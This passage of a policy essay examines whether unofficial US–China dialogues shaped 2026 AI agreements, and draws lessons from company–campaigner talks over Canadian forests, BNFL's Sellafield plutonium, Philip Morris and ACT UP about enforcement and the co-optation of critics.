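The dialogue probably made the agreement easier, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. The United States had already committed to human control of decisions about nuclear weapons in its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, so the idea did not need to come from a private meeting. Xi also had little reason to want a machine to share his authority over those weapons. Shanahan may still be right that years of discussion helped Chinese experts to see the promise as harmless to China. The Pugwash meetings seem to have done something similar for the case against missile defence.

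The influence of unofficial talks is harder to find in the agreements of 2026. The IDAIS statement from Venice asked governments to report AI incidents to one another two years before Trump and Xi agreed to do so. But the two governments could have reached this idea without the statement, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and a hotline is an obvious way for rival powers to avoid an accidental war. The Venice statement also asked for the registration of advanced models, which the two governments did not adopt. The promise on military decisions extends the two governments' 2024 nuclear agreement, which is its most obvious source.

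The people involved give little more support. Trade negotiators handled the AI talks, and the Treasury secretary did most of the public explaining. The computer scientists and former White House officials who make up most of the unofficial dialogues would not be the most obvious people to brief them. Some may have done so, but a government that values deniability would not announce it.

New AI models explain the timing of the talks better than private seminars do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose cyberattack abilities worried American and Chinese officials. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks the following month. Singer says that such models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale, which explains better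 than any private seminar why a Treasury secretary took charge of the subject. Trump and Xi were also trying to protect a trade truce, and an agreement on AI let them announce some cooperation.

The unofficial dialogues ran during both the failure of 2024 and the progress of 2026, so their existence alone can't explain the difference. They may have changed attitudes gradually. Shanahan has noticed that Chinese participants now say AI is too important not to discuss, even though their country is behind. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has run its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought similar to his company's. If Chinese and American researchers use comparable tests, their governments have something concrete to talk about. Meetings such as IDAIS probably helped to spread concern about these risks, but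 Chinese researchers can also read American papers and see what their own models do, so the meetings explain only part of the change.

Official AI talks would probably have resumed in 2026 without any unofficial ones. The unofficial talks may have made the official ones better prepared, but there is little public evidence of how much.

### The sceptics' case

Some officials doubt that people outside government can advance such talks at all. Hass said he had heard this view both while in government and after leaving it. It is reasonable to reply that outsiders have more time to think, but that helps only if officials read what the outsiders produce.

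Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that unofficial talks can show each side the other's red lines and how it makes decisions, and can gain time. But he said they need some support from both governments and can't make up for a lack of leadership. If he is right, these talks will achieve least when relations are worst, which is when their supporters consider them most valuable.

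Some American arguments for dialogue could also damage it. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, said at a public event in July 2026 that talking helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but it gives a Chinese researcher who reads it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

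AI companies can cause similar suspicion. In September 2026, American companies called for a global agreement to slow down the most advanced AI development, and NPR reports that the call was poorly received in China. A country that thinks it is behind can easily see a proposal to slow down as a request that it stay behind. Scientists who propose a slowdown in a private meeting are likely to meet the same suspicion, whatever their motives.

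Jeffrey Prescott, a former American official, argued in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, where Singer works, that the governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action at the summit in Washington. The incident channel is more than ceremony if someone answers it, but it would be better to find out whether anyone does before the first serious accident.

### Advice for organisers

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote the most detailed guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They drew on the Pugwash conferences, the 1975 Asilomar conference about the risks of genetic engineering, handbooks for Track II diplomacy and their own knowledge of the field. They say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, so the advice is mostly informed judgement. Heide went on to run the Safe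 AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

Guest and colleagues devote a chapter to the harm a dialogue can do. Participants may give away technical know-how about building more powerful AI. This could make companies unwilling to send anyone, leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and put those systems within reach of more people, some of them reckless. Guest and colleagues suggest setting a rule against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants carefully, and discussing concepts more than methods.

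The line can be hard to draw, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains some knowledge of biological weapons. Singer suggests that the two countries compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, but not share the exact prompts that extract sensitive information. That seems workable, although those prompts may be what the other country most needs to check its own models.

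Attending may also hurt the participants. Outsiders may accuse them of helping an adversary, or officials may think they are running their own foreign policy. Since participants are usually the people most worried about safety, a badly managed dialogue can weaken the cause it is meant to help. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided dealing with the Pugwash conferences for fear of such accusations. The conferences also lost credibility in the United States because they took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism.

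For meetings between the United States and China, Guest and colleagues recommend politically neutral funding and participants with varied views of the other country. They would also consider inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private deal between rivals. Singapore and Switzerland are good locations because both have fairly good relations with the American and Chinese governments.

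They also warn that discussing how powerful AI could become may make participants want it sooner. They advise organisers to avoid military uses of AI where possible, because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose. That advice is sensible for a meeting of computer scientists, but the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has discussed military AI for seven years. The clearest official promises so far, on nuclear weapons and on major military operations, are also about military AI. Accidental war may be the one AI danger that both governments already understood.

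Guest and colleagues suggest preparing a glossary of key terms, and think that experts from both countries could learn to cooperate by writing it. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an American who proposes talks on "AI safety" may be thinking of models that act against their developers' instructions, while a Chinese listener may think of hackers or political stability. Officials might have noticed some of the mismatch in Geneva earlier if they had first had to agree on what to call the talks.

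They also want each participant to know how little influence the others may have. If a Chinese scientist sounds sympathetic and her institute then does the opposite, the Americans may conclude that she lied, when she had no say in the decision. Knowing this in advance protects the relationship and stops participants from going home with exaggerated hopes.

They recommend never revealing who said what, but are less sure about hiding who attended. Keeping names secret protects participants from attack, while publishing them can give both the participants and the meeting more credibility. One compromise is to publish only some of the names. They see no point in hiding the guest list from governments, which would find out anyway. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that admitting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could call it a secret meeting.

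Finally, organisers should consider publishing a readout. Besides publicising the dialogue, it could change what each side expects of the other, which matters because each may skip safety measures only because it expects the other to skip them. As an invented example, suppose each country can either test its AI models thoroughly before release or skip the tests. Testing is worth 4 to a country if the other also tests and 0 if the other skips, while skipping is worth 2 whatever the other does. If a country thinks the other will test with probability *q*, the expected value of testing is 4*q*, which is higher than 2 only if *q* is above 0.5.

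Two countries that each put *q*, the probability that the other is worried about AI, at 0.4 will both skip the tests, although both would be better off if both tested. A joint statement by scientists whom each government trusts might raise *q* to 0.6, which would lead both to test. Each country only has to learn that the other is worried too, without becoming more generous or changing its mind about AI.

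The result changes if a country gains by skipping tests while the other is careful. Suppose that is worth 5. Skipping is then worth

5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*,

which is more than 4*q* for every possible value of *q*. No readout can help in this case, because each side would exploit the other's caution, and the two would need inspections or penalties instead. Bessent's insistence that American companies keep their lead suggests that Washington may see the situation more like this, at least for now.

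## Private talks between companies and campaigners in other industries

A campaign group can't build AI itself, as a rival government might, but it can make AI more expensive to develop. Logging and nuclear companies have argued with campaigners in a similar position for decades. Their private talks resemble AI disputes more closely than the Oslo or Pugwash talks do, and they began long enough ago to show which promises lasted.

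### The trouble with calling off a boycott

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing a harmful practice would cost a company $10 million and a successful boycott would cost it $50 million. The company can expect to save money by changing if the boycott has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. A campaign that has already won over a few large customers can raise that chance well above 20%, and the company then asks for talks.

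The campaigners then call off the boycott in return for a promise. Their volunteers move on to other causes and the customers sign new contracts. If the company now sees only a one in ten chance that the campaigners could repeat the boycott, breaking the promise would cost it $5 million on average and save it $10 million. The threat of another boycott is then too weak to enforce the promise, so the campaigners need something more durable, such as a law, before the pressure fades.

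### The Great Bear Rainforest

The Great Bear Rainforest covers about 6.4 million hectares of the Pacific coast of British Columbia, Canada. Campaigners coined the name in 1997 as part of their strategy, one of them, Valerie Langer, told The Globe and Mail. Four years earlier, police had arrested more than 900 people trying to stop logging at Clayoquot Sound, farther south, according to Coast Funds' *From Conflict to Collaboration* (2016). Blockades were poorly suited to the Great Bear's longer, more remote coast, so campaigners put pressure on the loggers' customers instead. In 1999 Home Depot, the American hardware chain, promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests.

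Logging companies, including Weyerhaeuser and Western Forest Products, began meeting privately with Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and other groups. Linda Coady, a Weyerhaeuser executive at the time, recalls in *The Big Dance* (MacLeod 2020) that "there was never any shortage of drama." An article on the website of the Rainforest Solutions Project, the environmental groups' joint organisation, describes thrown coffee cups and several points when the talks nearly collapsed. The two sides kept their arguments private but made their main proposals public.

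They called their forum the Joint Solutions Project. In July 2000, according to the Centre for Civil Society and Governance at the University of Hong Kong, the groups agreed to halt their market campaigns, and the two companies promised not to log in 30 sensitive watersheds. Anyone flying over the watersheds could see whether the companies were keeping this promise.

This bargain had the same weakness as the invented one. A critic told The Dominion, an independent Canadian newspaper, that the groups had given away too much, because a boycott takes time to start again. The groups and companies were also bargaining over land that neither owned. Nearly all of it was public, and First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of the region, claimed much of it but were not included when the talks began.

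The First Nations then negotiated directly with the provincial government, and in February 2006 they announced agreements to protect about two million hectares and to log the rest more gently. The Dominion complained that only 32 per cent of the land had gained protected status. Some First Nations were unhappy too. Ecosocialism Canada's *Mainstream enviros, timber industry shut First Nations out of "historic" deal* (2010) quotes a critic who said many of them felt "extremely burned" by a deal that campaigners had signed behind closed doors.

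The protection grew over the following ten years. The companies and groups were still working together in January 2014, when the Government of B.C. (2014) announced that they had sent it a proposal for more conservation. Ancient Forest Alliance's *Conservation and industry reach agreement on protecting old growth* (2014) says the proposal would raise forest protection to nearly 70 per cent, from 50 per cent in 2009. In February 2016 the province's premier announced a final agreement that protected 85 per cent of the forest, according to The World (2016), and the province put it into law that year. Comparing these percentages with the one for 2006 overstates the increase, because the 2006 figure is a share of all the land and the later ones are shares of the forest.

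The boycott was probably a large part of why the companies accepted the standstill of 2000, since they had little other reason to. It contributed less to the law, because the Supreme Court of Canada had strengthened First Nations' land rights in 1997 and 2004, giving the province its own reasons to settle with them.

### The Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement

Canada's boreal forest stretches from the Yukon to Newfoundland and is home to the threatened boreal caribou. Wendt reports in *Canadian Timber Companies in Landmark Environmental Deal* that Greenpeace, ForestEthics and others had run several effective "do not buy" campaigns against members of the Forest Products Association of Canada. In 2008 the association's head, Avrum Lazar, and Steve Kallick of the Pew Environment Group, an American conservation organisation, decided to look for common ground, according to Pew Charitable Trusts'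 *Success Story* (2011). Pew facilitated the talks, although it was also one of the environmental parties.

After two years of secret negotiations, 21 companies and nine environmental organisations announced what they called the world's largest conservation agreement on 18 May 2010. The companies suspended logging on nearly 29 million hectares, which held almost all the caribou habitat they controlled. The environmental groups suspended their boycotts, and both sides gave themselves three years to write permanent plans.

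Some of the terms stayed secret after the talks ended. The signatories published a 12-page summary of the 71-page agreement, and the Vancouver Media Co-op, a group of independent journalists, obtained the full text through a leak. According to The Dominion, the text let companies log an area of caribou range the size of Prince Edward Island while moving logging out of an area the size of Toronto, about a ninth as large. If that reading is right, the companies had never planned to log most of the 29 million hectares in those three years, and the agreement changed far less than the headline figure suggested.

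First Nations had no part in the talks. According to The Dominion, Lazar made clear in a newspaper interview that the industry had left them out deliberately. Like the opponents of Oslo, they learned of the deal and their exclusion from it at the same time. Rosanne Van Schie, who worked for Wolf Lake First Nation, objected that the agreement covered land First Nations held under treaty or still claimed (Melnitzer, 2010, *First Nations excluded from world's largest conservation agreement*). First Nations in Quebec and Labrador passed a resolution about the deal, and a campaign called "Scrap the CBFA" began.

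The signatories had recognized part of the problem. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Canadian Forest Industry and Environmental Groups Sign World's Largest Conservation Agreement* (2010) acknowledged First Nations' constitutional rights and reported that meetings with them and with provincial governments had begun. But the signatories were asking these governments, which could turn a pause in logging into permanent protection, to approve an agreement that others had already made.

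The partnership broke down within three years. In December 2012 Greenpeace left, accusing Resolute Forest Products, formerly the signatory AbitibiBowater, of building roads in an area the agreement had closed. Resolute denied it. In March 2013 Greenpeace apologised and withdrew the accusation, which it had based on inaccurate maps, but did not rejoin. Canopy, another of the nine, left that April because the agreement had not produced lasting protection. In May the remaining environmental groups suspended work with Resolute, and Resolute sued Greenpeace for 7 million Canadian dollars.

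Ten years after the signing, little of the agreement's main promise had become law. The federal government still listed the boreal caribou as threatened, and the provinces, which control most logging, had missed an October 2017 federal deadline for plans to protect the animals' habitat.

### The British Nuclear Fuels dialogue

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, ran the Sellafield site in north-west England, where it separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Its customers were mostly power companies, so campaigners could hardly organise a boycott. But in 1998 BNFL invited its critics to talk. According to Lowry (2003), an environmental researcher who took part, bad press and public hostility had worn the company down by then.

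The National Stakeholder Dialogue of British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) ran from 1998 to 2004, and more than 100 people came to the first workshop. According to the Environment Council's *Overview of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue 1998-2004* (2004), over 70 organisations and some 200 people took part, including trade unions, regulators, local councils, customers and environmental groups. BNFL paid about £4.5 million for the dialogue, but the Environment Council, a charity, ran it with outside facilitators. The full group met roughly every nine months. Working groups of about 20 people did the detailed work on waste, radioactive discharges, spent fuel, plutonium, security and the company's future.

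Participants published the working groups' reports in full but kept their discussions confidential, so outsiders could not learn who had argued for what. The published overview warned readers not to take anyone's participation as support for BNFL. The participants wrote their own ground rules, which were in their thirteenth version by 2004. One rule forbade them to question each other's integrity. It kept meetings civil, but a participant complained that company staff had once stuck to a claim they knew was inaccurate, and that the group lost two sessions as a result.

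BNFL faced plenty of outside pressure during the talks. In 1999 the public learned that its workers had falsified checks on fuel for Japan, and its chief executive resigned a few months later. BNFL had built a plant at Sellafield to make MOX, a fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium oxides. When the government approved the plant in 2001, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth challenged the decision in court. They lost, but Greenpeace's *Green groups win "partial victory" at Sellafield appeal* (2001) notes that the judges required the government to count construction costs before approving any future nuclear project.

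Several environmental groups, including Greenpeace, left the dialogue to concentrate on campaigning. Some former members said they had joined expecting the MOX plant to close, although the Environment Council said nobody had given this reason at the time. One small group said the dialogue took up perhaps two weekdays a week and suspected that BNFL had set it up to keep campaigners busy. The organisers tried to fill the gap with "reflectors", people who knew the environmental movement and could describe its views without representing it. Local residents never had seats of their own, and several government departments, including the Treasury, were missing or barely represented.

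The participants hired outside evaluators near the end of the dialogue. CAG Consultants' *An Evaluation of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue* (2004) drew on more than 40 interviews, questionnaires, discussion groups and observation of meetings. It found that former enemies trusted one another more. Managers had become more willing to hear criticism, and BNFL had added skill in dealing with outsiders to its job descriptions. Every current participant thought the dialogue had influenced the company.

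The evaluators could not confirm that influence because nobody had recorded BNFL's plans before the talks and many recommendations had no deadlines. The people who responded were also the ones most likely to be satisfied. Twenty-seven of 145 current members returned the main questionnaire, as did only four of the 12 former members sampled. The evaluators worked under a steering group of participants, but they still criticised secrecy over payments to some members.

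The best evidence that the dialogue influenced BNFL concerns plutonium. BNFL wanted to turn its stock into MOX fuel and at first would not discuss alternatives. Members of the dialogue persuaded it to study immobilisation, which means locking plutonium into a solid such as a ceramic so that thieves cannot easily use it. One participant said the dialogue had pushed at "what may have been a slowly opening door". Another explanation for BNFL's change is that the government was about to take over the plutonium, so the company would no longer have to pay for whichever option was chosen.

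Participants had trouble getting their ideas accepted by BNFL's board, and even more trouble getting them to the government. One participant recalled that the BNFL managers in one working group agreed that separating more plutonium was "a nonsense", but the board did not. Michael Meacher, the environment minister, told Parliament in October 2001 that the dialogue was meant to help BNFL's policy, not his department's (Hansard, 2001). According to Lowry, members presented the plutonium report to an adviser to the prime minister, Tony Blair, in 2003. That July, Blair told Parliament that he knew of no representations on the subject.

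The new Nuclear Decommissioning Authority took over Sellafield in 2005, and BNFL, the company that had received the advice, was soon broken up. In 2009 the government was still asking interested parties what to do with the plutonium, according to The Environment Council (2009). In 2011 it said it preferred to turn the plutonium into MOX fuel, the opposite of what the working group had proposed. The authority closed the existing MOX plant the same year, after it had produced a small fraction of its planned output. In January 2025 the government chose immobilisation, as the group had advised, but after 22 years and a change of owner it is hard to credit the dialogue with the decision.

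### Pressure, absence and proof

| | Great Bear | Boreal | BNFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure before the talks | Blockades, then boycotts | Boycotts | Bad press and public hostility |
| Pressure during the talks | Boycotts, which the groups halted in 2000 | Boycotts, which the groups suspended in 2010 | Lawsuits by groups outside the dialogue, a scandal and a planned break-up |
| Who was missing | First Nations at first, but they later negotiated with the province | First Nations and provincial governments | Groups that left, residents and parts of government |
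| Could outsiders check the promises? | Yes, by looking at the valleys and later by consulting the law | In part, but signatories disagreed over maps | Seldom, because few recommendations had deadlines |
| Could participants leave and speak? | Yes, and they could try to restart the boycott | Yes, and two groups left publicly | Yes, but they had to keep discussions confidential |
| Ten years on | Stronger protection, in law | Groups had left and the main promise was not law | Government preferred the opposite policy on plutonium |

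Boycotts led companies to negotiate over both forests, but only the Great Bear Rainforest deal lasted. The clearest difference is that the governments with authority over that forest adopted the deal's terms. After the boycotts stopped, the Boreal deal depended on the signatories' goodwill toward each other, and a dispute over one map ended Greenpeace's.

The people putting the most pressure on BNFL were not in the talks, but that arrangement can work. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a paper on how activists try to change companies, discusses the "radical flank effect", in which confrontational groups affect how companies deal with moderate ones. A company that fears Greenpeace may offer more to a quieter group. But someone in the talks has to turn that fear into a specific promise, and the BNFL working groups could only give advice.

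An AI developer's promise resembles the BNFL recommendations more than the agreement on the 30 watersheds, because campaigners can photograph a logged valley but can't see from outside whether a company ran a safety test properly or gave it enough time. A group that gives up its public campaign in return for such a promise would need access for auditors, or a law that requires the company to report its results.

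### What more cases might show

Three cases can disprove a general claim more easily than they can support one. The Boreal agreement shows that a boycott followed by a signed deal does not guarantee results, but it does not establish that including First Nations would have saved the deal. The agreement also covered a far larger area than the Great Bear deal, under several provincial governments, and any of these differences could explain why it failed while the Great Bear deal lasted. Two of the cases come from the same industry in the same country and involved some of the same campaigners. All three are well known, so the sample excludes talks that collapsed before anyone announced them.

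A larger sample of private talks would help most if it included those that failed. *Negotiating with Environmental Activists in the Shadow of Regulation* uses regulatory records on American electricity companies from 1990 to 2015 to identify when activists negotiated with a company and whether they reached an agreement. Electricity companies often lack a brand the public would recognise, so activists challenge them before regulators. If the talks fail, the regulator decides. This would be a fair model for AI companies that sell mainly to other businesses, but AI has no such regulator.

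The study's hypotheses are that agreements are harder to reach when activists use protest tactics, when the company does more environmental damage and when other groups are pulling the company in another direction. Another hypothesis is that generous regulatory conditions widen the range of possible deals and reduce these obstacles. Protest could therefore make a company more willing to talk but make the talks harder to finish. The Great Bear groups may have avoided this problem, but weakened their threat, by halting their campaign once they had a standstill.

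*Companies' political leanings influence engagement with activists* (2019) describes research by Forrest Briscoe of Penn State and colleagues, who found that liberal-leaning companies were more likely than conservative-leaning ones to work with activists of all kinds. Briscoe linked this openness to employees' politics, so a concession may sometimes reflect what the staff already wanted. If an AI developer's researchers share its critics' worries, the critics may win a promise without a boycott. They would still need a way to enforce it, because the researchers could resign or the board could overrule them.

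## How dialogue can co-opt critics

A company can gain from talks with its critics even if it promises them nothing. Critics who help shape a decision find it harder to attack that decision later, and other people may assume that a company that talks to its critics is behaving responsibly. Both effects can occur whether or not the company intends them.

### Responsibility without power

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the theory of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots*, his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The American government created the TVA in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity and fertiliser in a poor part of the South, where many people distrusted Washington. To win them over, the TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions.

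Selznick found that this meant different things for different groups. Ordinary farmers joined county associations that helped to distribute and test the TVA's fertiliser. They did much of the work and came to feel that the programme was theirs, but had little say over its purpose. Selznick called this formal co-optation. People in this position share "the responsibility for power rather than power itself", a phrase quoted in Holdo's *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism*.

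The agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers, did much better. They had enough friends in Congress to threaten the TVA, so its leaders quietly let them run its farm programme. They used this power to shrink the publicly owned land around the new reservoirs and to turn the TVA against federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. Selznick called this informal co-optation, though the TVA probably changed more than the colleges did.

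Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, uses the word "co-optation" only for cases like the county associations. But the colleges matter too, because an AI developer that meets privately with both a senator and a theologian may do what the senator wants and give the theologian no influence.

### Six steps an outsider could check

Co-optation is usually gradual. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, Coy and Hedeen (2005) studied community mediation, a movement that began in the United States in the late 1970s. Its supporters wanted neighbours to settle disputes among themselves, without the cost and delay of the courts. Over the next 25 years the movement grew closer to the court system it was meant to replace. Coy and Hedeen divide the process into four stages, each with several steps, and describe degrees of co-optation, so a movement can be partly co-opted.

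A private dialogue may last only a few days, so it needs a shorter list of checks for co-optation. The first is whom the company invited, since it may choose only critics who already partly agree with it. An observer could list the groups that sued, protested against or lobbied against the company in the past year, then count how many were invited, including those that declined.

The company may also set an agenda that avoids its most important decisions. It might ask its guests how a chatbot should talk about death but never whether to release it. Observers could ask whether guests could add items, and whether any item concerned a decision the company had not yet made.

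Confidential information can silence the people who receive it. For example, a campaigner may be about to say publicly that she suspects a model failed a safety test. If the company then shows her the result under a non-disclosure agreement, she may stay silent for fear that publishing her earlier suspicion would look like a breach. An expiry date and an exemption for anything participants already knew or later learn elsewhere can reduce this risk.

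Some guests receive grants, fees or a place on an advisory board. Annual accounts and conflict-of-interest statements often show the payments. Status is harder to trace, though people sometimes advertise it in their biographies.

Meetings also take up critics' time, as one small group complained of the British Nuclear Fuels dialogue. An observer could compare how many lawsuits, press releases and submissions to legislators a group produced before and during the talks. A fall would benefit the company, but it would not show that the company had planned it.

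Finally, the company may cite its guests' attendance as an endorsement. This step is the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the company's speeches, website and testimony to legislators. Guests can say whether they agreed to the mention and whether the company also reported their objections.

All six steps can have innocent explanations. A company may meet only moderates because the radicals stayed away, and may need secrecy because the test results would help criminals. Outsiders can seldom tell what a company intended without seeing its internal documents. Those of the cigarette company Philip Morris became public through lawsuits.

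### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris began Project Sunrise in 1995 and planned to continue it until 2006. It was meant to ensure that smoking and the company stayed socially acceptable. One part of the project, "Fair Play", aimed to weaken the campaign against tobacco. *Project Sunrise*, on the University of Bath researchers' website Tobacco Tactics, quotes a 1996 document in which the company attributed the campaigners' strength to their funding, credibility and unity. The company proposed to reduce all three, partly by driving "a wedge between various anti groups".

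Company staff planned to rank the groups from "moderate" to "extreme" and work with the moderates. Joshua Slavitt, the company's policy issues director, suggested offering the moderates help with laws against selling cigarettes to children. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the cooperation. If it refused, Slavitt wrote, "we have an opportunity to question the true agenda of tobacco control advocates." The offer posed little threat to the company's sales, since research suggests that such laws do not reduce smoking among young people.

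The company put at least part of the plan into practice. Its consultants researched campaign groups between 1997 and 1999 for a database called Common Ground. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, an American youth organisation, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking programme. Tobacco campaigners objected, and many state and local clubs refused to take part. Company staff concluded that next time they should approach local groups first, because critics would find that harder to notice and stop.

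The documents are excellent evidence of what Philip Morris intended but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Its staff drafted articles attacking the campaigners, but newspapers apparently printed almost none of them. The share of Americans who thought well of the company rose from 23 per cent in 1999 to 39 per cent in 2000, but the company was also spending heavily on advertising its good works. After 1998, staff knew their papers could become public, so they may have written less down.

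Moderate critics can gain something important from working with a company, even if it plans to exploit the partnership. In 2003 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of Philip Morris's main opponents, reportedly negotiated with the company over a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Philip Morris publicly called this a "partnership", which dismayed the campaigners, and the bill failed. But a later version, which both sides supported, became law in 2009. It gave the FDA power over cigarettes and banned most flavours, although rival companies complained that it would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. Philip Morris improved its reputation, and the campaigners won regulation they had wanted for years.

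### AIDS activists on the trial committees

Activists in New York formed ACT UP in 1987 to demand faster research and treatment for AIDS. In October 1988, more than 1,000 people besieged the FDA's headquarters. Some members were also teaching themselves how drug trials worked. They argued that strict rules could spoil a trial's results, because desperate patients might secretly take medicines the trial forbade.

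Many researchers came to agree. In 1990, after another large protest, the government's AIDS Clinical Trials Group opened its meetings and gave activists seats on its committees. Trials began to accept a wider range of patients and let them keep taking medicines that prevented infections. Unlike the TVA's farmers, the activists had changed decisions that mattered to them. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells the activists' story in his 1996 book *Impure Science*.

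But their success divided the movement. The activists who had learned the language of trials became harder for other members to follow, and they seemed to some members too close to the officials. In 1991 some members proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials for six months. They were angry about a trial that gave pregnant women the drug AZT to protect their babies, because they thought it neglected the women's health. In January 1992 several of the treatment specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which people could join only by invitation. Results from the AZT trial in 1994 showed that the drug had cut transmission from mother to child by about two-thirds. This was a good reason to have held the trial, but it didn't answer the complaint about the women's own treatment.

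Some people who stayed in ACT UP thought officials had co-opted those who left to form TAG, but TAG's later behaviour mostly suggests otherwise. In 1992 it published a long criticism of how AIDS research was run at the National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial committees. The following year, Congress strengthened the central office for that research, much as TAG had wanted.

In 1994 TAG asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new Roche drug, before a larger trial. People who had once protested at the FDA for faster approvals now wanted a slower one, and other activists were furious. But TAG could point to the evidence that had changed its mind. A large European trial had found that taking AZT early did not prolong patients' lives, although their blood tests had looked promising.

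TAG had also accepted money from Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT and competed with Roche. A suspicious observer could see that as another motive for its letter. But TAG's scientific reasons were public, so other researchers could judge them without trusting TAG.

### Why a company might prefer independent critics

Holdo thinks the powerful don't always want to co-opt their critics, though people who fear co-optation often assume they do. Leaders whom the public distrusts may need the approval of someone more trusted, and a critic who has visibly given in can't provide it. Holdo calls the alternative to co-optation "conditional cooperation", in which each side helps the other as long as it gets something in return and stays free to disagree. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson call the leaders' best aim in such cases "mutually assured autonomy".

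Holdo's main example is the relationship between Martin Luther King Jr. and President Lyndon Johnson. On 15 January 1965 Johnson told King by telephone to find the most ridiculous case of an official stopping a Black person from voting, and to repeat it everywhere. King was about to begin a campaign of marches in Selma, Alabama, but did not mention it, because Johnson would have disliked street protest. Johnson needed pressure from the movement to get a voting rights bill through Congress. He also stood to gain from the bill, since he had just won 94 per cent of the Black vote, and King pointed out that the only southern states Johnson had lost were five in which fewer than 40 per cent of Black people had registered. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. King later publicly opposed Johnson's war in Vietnam, so their cooperation had not stopped him from criticising the president.

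Holdo also studied Rosario, an Argentine city that invited residents to decide how to spend part of its budget after the financial crisis of 2001. Holdo's *Reasons of Power* (2016) gives three conditions that made it sensible for officials not to co-opt the residents. The crisis had destroyed people's trust in politicians, officials had come to believe in the process, and it could restore trust only if residents seemed independent.

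Holdo adds that co-optation is quite rare, citing the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson classified only five as co-opted, meaning that their opponents accepted them as legitimate but gave them nothing new. But most of the other 48 could not have been co-opted in this sense, because their opponents never accepted them. Of the 25 groups that Gamson judged to have won acceptance, one in five gained nothing else, and this rate is more relevant to a group that has just been invited to a dialogue.

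Holdo's argument also depends on what the public can see. Black Southerners could judge whether King had got them the vote, and people in Rosario could see whether the city had built what they asked for. When a dialogue is confidential, outsiders may learn only that it took place. A captured critic whom everyone still believes to be independent is more useful to the company than a truly independent one. The company's need for credible critics therefore protects them only if outsiders can tell whether they have been captured. A campaign group could help outsiders judge this by announcing before the talks what it wants and when it will leave if it doesn't get it.

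King also had a movement that could march without Johnson's permission. An academic who attends a company's workshop alone may have no comparable leverage beyond refusing to let the company use their name.

### Telling learning from capture

Calling critics co-opted because they became milder after private talks can be an insult that nobody can disprove. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, describes scholars who object that the concept of co-optation judges activists by standards of authenticity that have little to do with their experience. Some of these scholars want to keep morality out of the analysis, but Guevara Fino prefers to address it directly. It also helps to look for signs of co-optation that both the critic and the accuser could accept.

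The most important question is whether the organisation's decisions changed, because this concerns the company rather than the critic's character. The change also has to accomplish something. California Healthline describes a 2006 study of Philip Morris's decision to put health warnings on cigarettes sold abroad, after it had refused activists' requests for them. The company gained public and political advantage, but the warnings did not deter smokers, and in some countries many could not read or understand them. A change that requires the company to give up nothing is weak evidence that anyone influenced it.

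It also matters whether critics can name what changed their minds. "They had already paid an outside laboratory to repeat the test" is a fact that somebody could check, while "I now understand how seriously they take this" is only an impression. If a non-disclosure agreement prevents critics from giving the fact, they can still say what kind of evidence it was and ask the company to show it to an independent expert.

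Critics who have honestly changed their position on one question will usually still disagree with the developer about others, so continued public criticism is another sign that they have not been co-opted. But a co-opted critic might still complain about a minor feature while staying quiet about the next model.

Payment can also co-opt critics. Tobacco campaigners take the strictest position, which is to refuse the industry's money. According to *Public health round-up*, the head of the World Health Organization announced in 2019 that the WHO would not work with a foundation funded by Philip Morris, or with any other group that took tobacco money. *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development* quotes guidance under the international tobacco treaty that tells universities and professional associations to refuse the industry's money, whether direct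 or indirect. This rule is easy to enforce, and it makes sense for an industry whose main product kills many of its users. Applied to AI, it would exclude many of the researchers who understand the models best. A weaker rule would be to publish every payment and ask whether any change in the critic's views favors the payer.

None of these signs is reliable alone. Imagine 100 critics who have softened, of whom a company has captured 30 and persuaded 70 with good evidence. Suppose that 21 of the captured critics and 14 of the persuaded ones stop criticising the company in public. Someone who treats silence as proof of capture will be wrong about 14 of the 35 silent critics, or 40 per cent. Now suppose that 14 of the 21 silent captured critics cannot name what changed their minds, but only 2 of the 14 silent persuaded ones cannot. Someone who accuses only the silent critics who cannot name what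 changed their minds will be wrong about 2 of 16, or 12.5 per cent. The numbers are imaginary, but they show why it is worth asking silent critics what changed their minds before accusing them of having been captured.

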